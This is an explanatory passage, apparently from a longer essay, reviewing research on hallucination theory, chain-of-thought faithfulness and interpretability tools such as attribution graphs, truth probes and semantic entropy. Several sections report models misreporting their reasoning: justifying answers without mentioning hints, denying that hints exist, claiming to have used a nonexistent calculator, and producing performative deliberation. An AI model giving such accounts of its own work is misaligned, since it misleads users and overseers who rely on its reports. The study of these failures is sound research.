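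This gap is real but smaller than it may seem. The theory requires a standard for judging finished arguments, and logic provides an exact one for deduction. How the model arrived at an argument doesn't matter, so the theory can do without a process-based definition of reasoning like Lawrence and Maasch's. Ordinary inductive arguments are harder to judge. People can reasonably disagree about whether two hundred drowsy patients are enough to support a prediction about the next one, and while they do, nobody can say whether the argument belongs in $E$. Kalai and colleagues accept that their categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete.

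The scoring proposal has the same gap. Suppose a model assigns, from memory, a 95% probability to lorazepam being a benzodiazepine. Even with a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, it should answer, and it will probably get full marks whatever argument it gives. The penalty discourages low-confidence answers, but it doesn't discourage bad arguments for high-confidence ones. That would require grading the arguments. Many benchmarks already use language models as graders, but Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions, even in mathematics.

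### True statements that nobody has written

Inference can also lead to true statements that aren't in the training data, and the 2023 theory doesn't account for them. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the theory has no separate notion of truth. It treats as fact whatever the source of the training data could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. Strictly applied, this would count a correct conclusion drawn from two Wikipedia articles as a hallucination if no article stated it.

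Das and Srivastava use the word "innovation" for how readily a model writes statements that it hasn't seen. They prove that hallucination requires innovation and that innovation almost always leads to hallucination. More training data alone can't prevent this. Their proof relies on the original theory's assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That assumption is sensible for what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch, but not where the training data supports some conclusions better than others. If the training data includes the statements that every benzodiazepine is unsafe with alcohol and that diazepam is a benzodiazepine, it supports "diazepam is unsafe with alcohol" much better than a random statement about diazepam.

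Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that the original assumptions leave a model almost no chance of discovering anything. They think that scientific discoveries are neither arbitrary nor systematic, because people often reach them by abduction, starting from a plausible guess. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true given the training data. When a model writes statements from the frontier, its ratio of expected discoveries to expected hallucinations satisfies

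$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{hallucinations}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

If every frontier statement has a probability of 0.5, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination. At 0.9, it makes nine. In experiments with models trained to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, increasing the number of facts that appeared only once in the training data led to more discoveries. The same property predicts hallucination in another setting.

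This clearly improves on treating all unseen statements alike. But the frontier depends on how strongly the training data supports each statement, and Uzunoglu and colleagues leave out statements whose truth the data already settles. Both ideas concern what follows from the training data. So once the theory allows for new truths, it needs a standard of support from probability and logic, though it still doesn't need an account of how a model reasons.

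The *Nature* theorem doesn't assume that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It does make a similar assumption about birthdays, that each answer is random and independent of the others, which is nearly true.

### Whether "poor models" explain bad inferences

A few forms of argument recur often in the training data with different subjects, whereas a particular person's birthday may appear only once. The singleton rate therefore can't explain why a model gets the morphine argument wrong. Kalai and colleagues put such cases in another category, which they call poor models. If even the best model in a family misclassifies a fraction $\text{opt}$ of the test, every model in that family has an error rate of at least about $2\,\text{opt}$, minus the usual corrections.

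Their proven example is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it sees only "out of" both times. It can't tell when to write "her mind" and when to write "his mind", so over the two prompts it is wrong at least half the time. (With only two possible answers, the general bound is useless, because $|V|/|E| = 1$. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate one for multiple-choice questions.)

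The same proof works for inference. Suppose a trigram model receives the diazepam argument and then the morphine argument, each followed by "Does the conclusion follow?" The last two words of both prompts are the same, so the model gives "yes" the same probability both times and must be wrong at least half the time over the pair. The category can therefore cover bad inferences, and it explains them well when we know what a type of model can't represent.

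Modern models have limits of this kind too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one D. In the theory's terms, R1 is a better model for the task, whether or not it reasoned.

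Nobody has identified a comparable obstacle for the morphine argument. The argument is too short for a transformer's limited depth to matter, and it doesn't depend on individual letters. But Kalai and colleagues also use "poor model" for cases where a family of models could represent the pattern but the particular model fits it badly. That description applies to a model that accepts the morphine argument, but it adds little to the observation that the model got the argument wrong. Another of their categories is distribution shift, which covers prompts unlike the training data, such as a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Distribution shift is a plausible cause of mistakes on that question, but a less plausible one for the morphine argument, because its fallacy is ancient and appears in many textbooks.

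Imitation is a better candidate. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training data because this makes their result stronger, and they expect real data to lead to more errors. People constantly make arguments with the same form as the morphine argument, so a model could learn the pattern from them. Or the model could be judging whether conclusions sound true, as *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* found that models do. The theorem is compatible with either cause, so we can't use it to determine which one operates in a given model. Defining reasoning wouldn't help either, because logic already classifies the morphine argument exactly. We would have to investigate how the model got from the premises to its answer.

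## Do a model's written steps show how it reached its answer?

A model's chain of thought is the obvious place to look for how it got from premises to answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the process that produced the answer. If chains of thought are faithful, anyone can apply Lawrence and Maasch's definition by checking the steps against the rules. Otherwise, checking the steps would assess only the text.

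Faithfulness matters most when the reader can't check the argument. Suppose the woman with chest pain tells a chatbot that she has probably strained a muscle, and it writes a sensible-looking argument that agrees with her. Its agreement is some evidence that she is right if her symptoms led it to that answer, but none if it agreed because she had suggested it, even if the text is identical in both cases.

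### Valid, faithful and helpful steps

People debating chains of thought often confuse three properties of the written steps. Steps are valid if each one follows from what came before, faithful if they show how the model got its answer, and helpful if writing them makes the answer more likely to be right. Nwadike and colleagues ask evaluators to measure validity and faithfulness separately. Each example below has one property without the other two.

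| Example | Valid | Faithful | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model recalls that diazepam is unsafe with alcohol, then writes the diazepam argument as if it had worked this out | Yes | No | No |
| A model infers that morphine is a benzodiazepine because it is unsafe with alcohol, and writes exactly that, but would have answered "opioid" if asked to reply at once | No | Yes | No |
| A model writes out a search of the wrong maze, and solves the right one more often than a model that writes no steps | No | No | Yes |

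The first two are invented, but the maze example comes from an experiment.

### Influences that the steps leave out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote chains of thought justifying that answer without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task. The shoppers similarly didn't mention position when they explained their choice of stockings.

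According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post by a critic of this literature, the experiment refutes a naive picture in which the question determines the steps and the steps alone determine the answer. But it doesn't show that the steps had no effect on the answer. The pattern may have led the model to write a slanted argument, which then led to the answer. In that case, the steps helped produce the answer but didn't mention the pattern that slanted them.

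Anthropic's researchers ran similar tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option (A). When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%, and for many kinds of hint the rate was below 20%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers made models mention hints more often at first, but the gains quickly levelled off, according to a post about the tests.

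The rates depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, though that still leaves about a quarter of the answers changed by a hint with no mention of it. The paper's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, its standard for acknowledging one was looser, and the model may have changed between the two tests. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's test of 12 open models, in which the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Reasoning models do seem to acknowledge hints more often than other models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that three of them did so more often than seven ordinary models, including GPT-4o.

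### Changing or removing the steps

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic also tested the steps by altering them. They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes, or replaced the whole text with dots, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't relied on the steps. In one family of models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, a model with 13 billion depended on its steps more than the smaller and larger ones did.

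*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeats the experiment with other models and argues that the measure partly reflects how accurate a model is. A model that already knows every answer will give the same answers with or without steps, so it will look unfaithful even if its steps describe what it did. We therefore can't conclude that the 13-billion-parameter model was the most honest.

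Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step separately. The researchers, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, slightly altered the numbers in a step and asked the model for its answer straight away. They recorded how far this moved the probability of the answer that the model had originally reached. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, and averaged the sizes of the two changes:

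$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

TTS stands for "True-Thinking Score". Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they aren't. The score is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16$. The first test alone would make the step seem almost useless, because the earlier steps already contained most of what the model needed.

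Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps looked like careful checking. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model gave the wrong answer despite the check.

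These percentages probably overstate how much of the text has no effect on the answer. Because the model has to answer immediately after each step, an early step such as "let x be the number of red marbles" may not affect the answer yet, even if everything later depends on it. Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and found that accuracy hardly fell, but that may be because the remaining steps already contained the results of the deleted ones.

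A training experiment partly answers this objection. After training on 300 shortened chains, a smaller Nemotron model wrote 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. So the model could do without about a third of its text. (Zhao and colleagues call this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share of tokens that remained.)

Other studies find that the steps near the end matter least. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often switch from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and that later steps don't change that answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that steps stop mattering roughly 70–85% of the way through. Zhao and colleagues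 found instead that later steps matter more on average, possibly because their test misses early steps with delayed effects.

Text that a model writes after settling on an answer isn't necessarily deceptive, since people also check a sum after finishing it. But it is misleading if it reads as though the question were still open. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared when nine models seemed to settle on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in their text. The two matched on only 61.9% of steps, and the most common kind of mismatch was what the paper calls "confabulated continuation".

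### Dots in place of steps

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), from New York University, tested whether the steps need to mean anything. On certain artificial tasks, small transformers that produced a row of dots before answering did as well as ones that wrote out their steps. They needed special training on problems whose parts can be worked out at the same time, and Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". The experiment supports his claim that a chain of thought can be meaningless, but it doesn't show that ordinary ones are.

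Newer models can use filler text without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from school contests.

| Before answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| The numbers from 1 to 300 | 51% |
| The numbers from 1 to 3,000 | 50% |
| The problem, stated five times | 51% |
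| Written reasoning | 91% |

Filler added six percentage points and written reasoning added 45. Ten times as much filler was no better, so the length of the text can't explain the difference, and what the model writes must matter too. On arithmetic problems, filler even cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. They then converted the internal numbers that the model computes at each dot into the token those numbers most strongly indicated. For example, a model asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon should find 74 and 6, then add them. On questions like this, the first number typically appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer.

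When the model got the sum wrong, the two atomic numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so it had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them. A reader who saw only dots couldn't have told this bad inference from a made-up premise. To test whether the answer depended on these internal numbers, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one problem's dots to another's. On systems of equations, this changed the answer 35% of the time, though seldom to the other problem's answer.

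They also had DeepSeek V3 write out its steps for the equations, and each intermediate value appeared inside the model just before the model wrote it down. With dots instead of steps, the values formed across the layers in the same order as when the model answered at once, but were spread over the extra positions. So the written steps did more than give the model room for its usual hidden computation. It seems to have worked out each value as it wrote, as one would expect if the steps were faithful. However, DeepSeek V3 isn't a reasoning model, and the researchers gave it examples in a fixed format to follow, so its steps were tidier than most.

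### Searching the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, asked whether steps have to be correct to be helpful. Since ordinary prose is hard to check automatically, they used mazes and a standard search algorithm called A*. It explores a maze square by square, always continuing from the available square $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. A square four moves from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, scores $4 + 5 = 9$. The algorithm can print a line for every square it adds to its list or finishes with, and another program can check this record line by line.

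The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One learned from the mazes and their solutions alone. Another also saw a record of the search before each solution. For a third, they shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the search record from another maze, followed by the correct solution to the maze given. They tested all three on new mazes of the same kind.

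| Training | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with valid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | No steps |
| Correct steps | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Steps from another maze | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on irrelevant steps also wrote irrelevant steps, but it did slightly better than the one trained on correct steps. With a different kind of training maze, it led by more, 89% to 56%. Steps can therefore be very helpful without being valid, at least in small models trained on one task.

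Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that valid steps don't reliably predict a correct solution, since otherwise the 97.7% would be 100%. That standard is too strict, because one wrong entry makes a whole record invalid. Their other results are more convincing. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 52% of correct solutions came with valid steps. For one model, reinforcement learning raised the share of mazes solved from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of those solutions with valid steps from 81% to 43%. The training rewarded only the solution, so it didn't discourage invalid steps.

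These results don't show that a model trained on correct steps ignores them. When the researchers shuffled only some of the records, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the share of shuffled records grew. They conclude that consistent training data matters more than meaningful steps. But we would also expect accuracy to fall if a model trained mostly on correct steps had come to rely on them, because unreliable steps would then lead to wrong answers.

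### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose group ran the maze experiments, thinks people should stop treating these texts as thoughts. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper presented at ICML in 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that chains of thought sound human because models learned from human writing. They don't consider an "aha" from DeepSeek-R1 evidence of a sudden insight. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so training does little to make the steps valid or faithful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he also doubted reinforcement learning encourages faithful steps.

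They add that readable steps can do harm. In one of their group's studies, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the chain of thought or a summary of it. In another, the long chains from DeepSeek-R1 worked best for training other models, but readers found them the hardest to follow.

Kambhampati's own explanation of how reasoning models work is "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. A model has absorbed a huge number of worked examples, and the text it writes makes it more likely to piece together a good answer from them. Kambhampati and colleagues describe such text as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $A$ such that

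$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

and training teaches the model to produce it. Nothing in the inequality requires $A$ to make sense to a person. Kambhampati also thinks it implausible that a model would describe its solution step by step before giving it, since, given how models learn, describing the steps is much harder than guessing the solution.

This hypothesis explains why irrelevant steps can help, but it explains less well why relevant ones help so much more in large models. If the words hardly mattered, the numbers from 1 to 300 should have helped Claude Opus 4.5 far more. Kambhampati accepts that related words may work better than unrelated ones, so the hypothesis can fit this result. But it then has to explain which words help, and for systems of equations the obvious answer is the ones that record intermediate results. It is also a stretch to call solving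 a new maze "retrieval", because the solution isn't stored anywhere.

*State over Tokens* (2025) takes the more moderate view that the tokens carry information from one pass through the network to the next, and that this role is separate from what the words mean in English. A knot in a handkerchief can remind someone to buy milk, though nobody else could tell that by looking at it. Similarly, a model's answer could depend on every word of its chain of thought even if those words don't accurately describe what the model did.

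### Tasks that are too hard without the steps

The hints in Anthropic's tests, such as "the answer is (A)", were so easy to use that a model could benefit from them without mentioning them in its steps. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the tests with harder clues on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. Each problem had a whole number as its answer, to make guessing impractical, and the model had failed it in all ten attempts without the clue.

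One of the 131 clues was an email exchange containing a puzzle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. According to the emails, adding 4 to the puzzle's solution, 11, gives the target answer, 15. METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't work out without writing steps. Only three were plausible cases of a model neither showing its working nor mentioning the clue.

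METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it did either of these things. In METR's hypothetical example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This counts as faithful because the model shows the arithmetic, even though it invented the dream. When METR required the model to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even with hard clues. So on hard tasks the steps nearly always showed the inference, but they could still misrepresent where a premise came from. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which may have made them more likely to disclose that they had.

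Difficulty also matters when there are no hints. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at different points in their reasoning and made them answer. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's internal numbers, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge from the text alone whether the model had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the first two methods could identify the answer long before Gemini could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at more similar rates.

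Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast the probe and Gemini gained accuracy as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science, so some of that model's deliberation was for show even on the harder science questions.

They also found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. This is evidence against treating all such phrases as imitation, though the researchers couldn't consistently match specific phrases to specific shifts.

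Most of these experiments used models whose full chains of thought are public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't release the raw chains of thought from their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine, so outsiders can't repeat most of the tests on the strongest models. Those models can also do more without writing anything down, so they may depend on written steps only for tasks harder than the ones in these studies.

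The four drug arguments are easy and take only one step each, so the text is weak evidence of how a model reached its conclusion. A model that writes the morphine argument may have made that bad inference, or it may have reached its answer another way and added the argument afterwards. A long calculation that the model can't do without writing out the steps is much better evidence, though harder to read.

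## Can inference and fabrication be told apart inside the model?

A model's written steps are weak evidence of how it reached an easy conclusion, so some researchers study the computation itself. Each layer of a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the model's files can record these numbers, or change them and see how the output changes. Working out what the numbers represent is harder, because a single artificial neuron usually has many unrelated functions.

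### Tracing a computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network, which is easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the model. Most of its 30 million units, called features, are inactive at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others, and discard the weak links. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram that links the words of the prompt to the model's next word through the remaining features. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

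The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The graph contained both a path through Texas and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

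The swap is good evidence that the middle step helped produce the answer. A reader of the text couldn't have discovered this, because "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A medical example looks more like abduction. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and nausea, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". Its features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt hadn't mentioned the condition. With those features suppressed, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder problems it had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

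Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small part of what the model does and leave out how it comes to attend to one word over another. The cases therefore show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but we can't use them to estimate how common the mechanisms are.

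### Computing one way and explaining another

To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. This method gives the exact answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this conversation had the same features as before.

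Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, while training shaped how it adds in whatever way improved its predictions. The explanation is a good argument that 36 + 59 = 95, but it is also a confabulation in the clinical sense, because it fills a gap without reporting how the model reached the answer.

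The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected contexts, including a list of academic references. There, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A network that had only memorised answers to sums would not be expected to use the same feature here, so this is some evidence that the model learned a general rule.

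In another case, a user asked Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that this number came from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4 or for 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's steps changed to reach the new one.

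They compared this with two other prompts. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it actually calculating the square root of 64, and it got 8 whatever answer the user suggested. When it needed the cosine and the user suggested no answer, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation.

The 0.8 complicates any attempt to separate inference from fabrication. If five times the cosine is 4, the cosine is 0.8. The model correctly inferred this from the user's suggestion, then presented the result as independent support for that suggestion. The fabrication is the implied claim about where 0.8 came from. A chatbot that agreed with the woman with chest pain in this way might make no bad inferences. Tests that only vary the hint can detect its influence, but tracing also located the step where it entered. The graphs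 didn't show why the model used the hint.

### Recognising a name

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and replied that it had no record of him. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

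The same circuit may explain a hallucination that nobody had induced. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. Suppressing these features enough made the model decline to answer. So recognising a name can switch off the default refusal even if the model doesn't know the particular fact. This could help explain made-up references, many of which the singleton rate doesn't explain.

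The circuit is only part of the mechanism, though. The researchers had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get clear effects, and boosting the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in open models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right. One feature responded to real names such as "Yellow Submarine" and another to invented ones such as "Turquoise Submarine". Boosting the second feature made the smallest model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar names, and could also cause a refusal about a famous player. The boost also weakened the attention that normally retrieves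 facts about a name. The features were already present before chat training, so chat training probably repurposed an existing mechanism.

The best feature they found for predicting a Gemma chat model's wrong answers also responded to sentences about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Its AUROC was 0.73, which means it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

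All this concerns gaps in knowledge. A circuit that checks for familiarity would do little to prevent the morphine argument, because "morphine" and "benzodiazepine" are both familiar words.

### Probes for truth

A probe takes a more direct approach. Researchers record a model's activations $h$ on many statements labelled true or false, and fit a small classifier such as

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

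where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, often called a truth direction. If the probe works on statements it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that goes along with truth. Several such probes do work, which counts against the claim that models have no internal representation of truth.

But a probe may have learned something narrower than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes an early set of probes that failed on negated statements, and probes trained on one task that failed on others until researchers trained them on more than 40 varied datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks relied on nearly separate sets of activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, found that more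 capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. The evidence suggests that models have several task-specific signals related to truth, which may become more unified as models improve.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss the bad inference in the lorazepam argument, because every statement in it is true.

### Semantic entropy

Another way to detect fabrication is to ask the same question repeatedly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses ten answers per question. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, then measures how widely they are spread across the groups. This measure is also entropy, but it is calculated from each group's share of the answers instead of from token probabilities.

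If all ten answers mean the same thing, the only group has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. If they divide evenly over five meanings, each group has a share of 0.2, and

$$H = -5 \times 0.2 \times \log_2 0.2 \approx 2.32 \text{ bits}.$$

High semantic entropy, which means that a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, is a sign that the model is making something up, because its answer depends on chance. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, scored 0.69, as did a probe trained on the models' activations. The probe did worse on kinds of question it hadn't been trained on, whereas semantic entropy needs no labelled examples. The tests included arithmetic word problems, so the method can catch some unstable reasoning as well as invented facts.

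The method depends on grouping answers by meaning, and the grouping can go wrong. It treats two answers as having the same meaning if each follows from the other, and it relies on language models to judge what follows from what. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

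More seriously, the method can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. Ten answers that morphine is a benzodiazepine have an entropy of 0, the same as ten correct answers that it is an opioid. Sebastian Farquhar, who led the study, acknowledged this in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement, adding that the most dangerous failures are "confident and systematic". A bad inference can easily be this kind of mistake. If a model has learned to reason backwards from "unsafe with alcohol" to "benzodiazepine", sampling it again will usually produce the same error.

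### Validity and plausibility inside the model

To detect that error, researchers need internal signs of bad inference rather than missing knowledge, and they could look for them in how a model represents validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* defines a validity direction as the model's average activations when it called an argument valid minus its average activations when it called one invalid. The paper defines a plausibility direction in the same way, using statements that the model called true or false.

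The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged between 0.53 and 0.64 in the two models the researchers studied most closely. The validity direction had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13 with the direction for an unrelated yes-or-no distinction about word categories. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could also change whether the model classified an argument as valid, so the overlap affects what models do.

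The results for one of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, correspond to the four drug arguments.

| Kind of argument | Drug example | Correct verdicts, answering at once | Correct verdicts, with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | Diazepam | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, false conclusion | Amoxicillin | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | Lorazepam | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | Morphine | 98% | 100% |

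Confusing validity with plausibility helps a model that knows morphine is an opioid reach the right verdict on the morphine argument, so only the lorazepam argument exposes the confusion. The researchers reduced the confusion by adjusting the activations to separate the two directions, which also made the models more accurate. This is the clearest internal explanation so far of a logical error, and the researchers could look for it only because logic had already determined which arguments were valid.

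### Signs of a bad step

Longer chains of thought need a method that can judge each step. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, built an attribution graph for every step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote (*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, 2025). They trained a classifier to recognise bad steps from properties of the graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. The tasks were artificial arithmetic, Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false) and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives AUROC scores.

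| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best rival method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The method outperformed the other methods on tasks it had trained on, but it transferred poorly to other tasks, and two of the scores were below chance. Bad steps seem to look different in each kind of task, so these results show no sign of a general mark of faulty reasoning. The scores also overstate how useful the method would be in practice. To catch 95% of the bad steps, it had to flag 37% of the good steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K.

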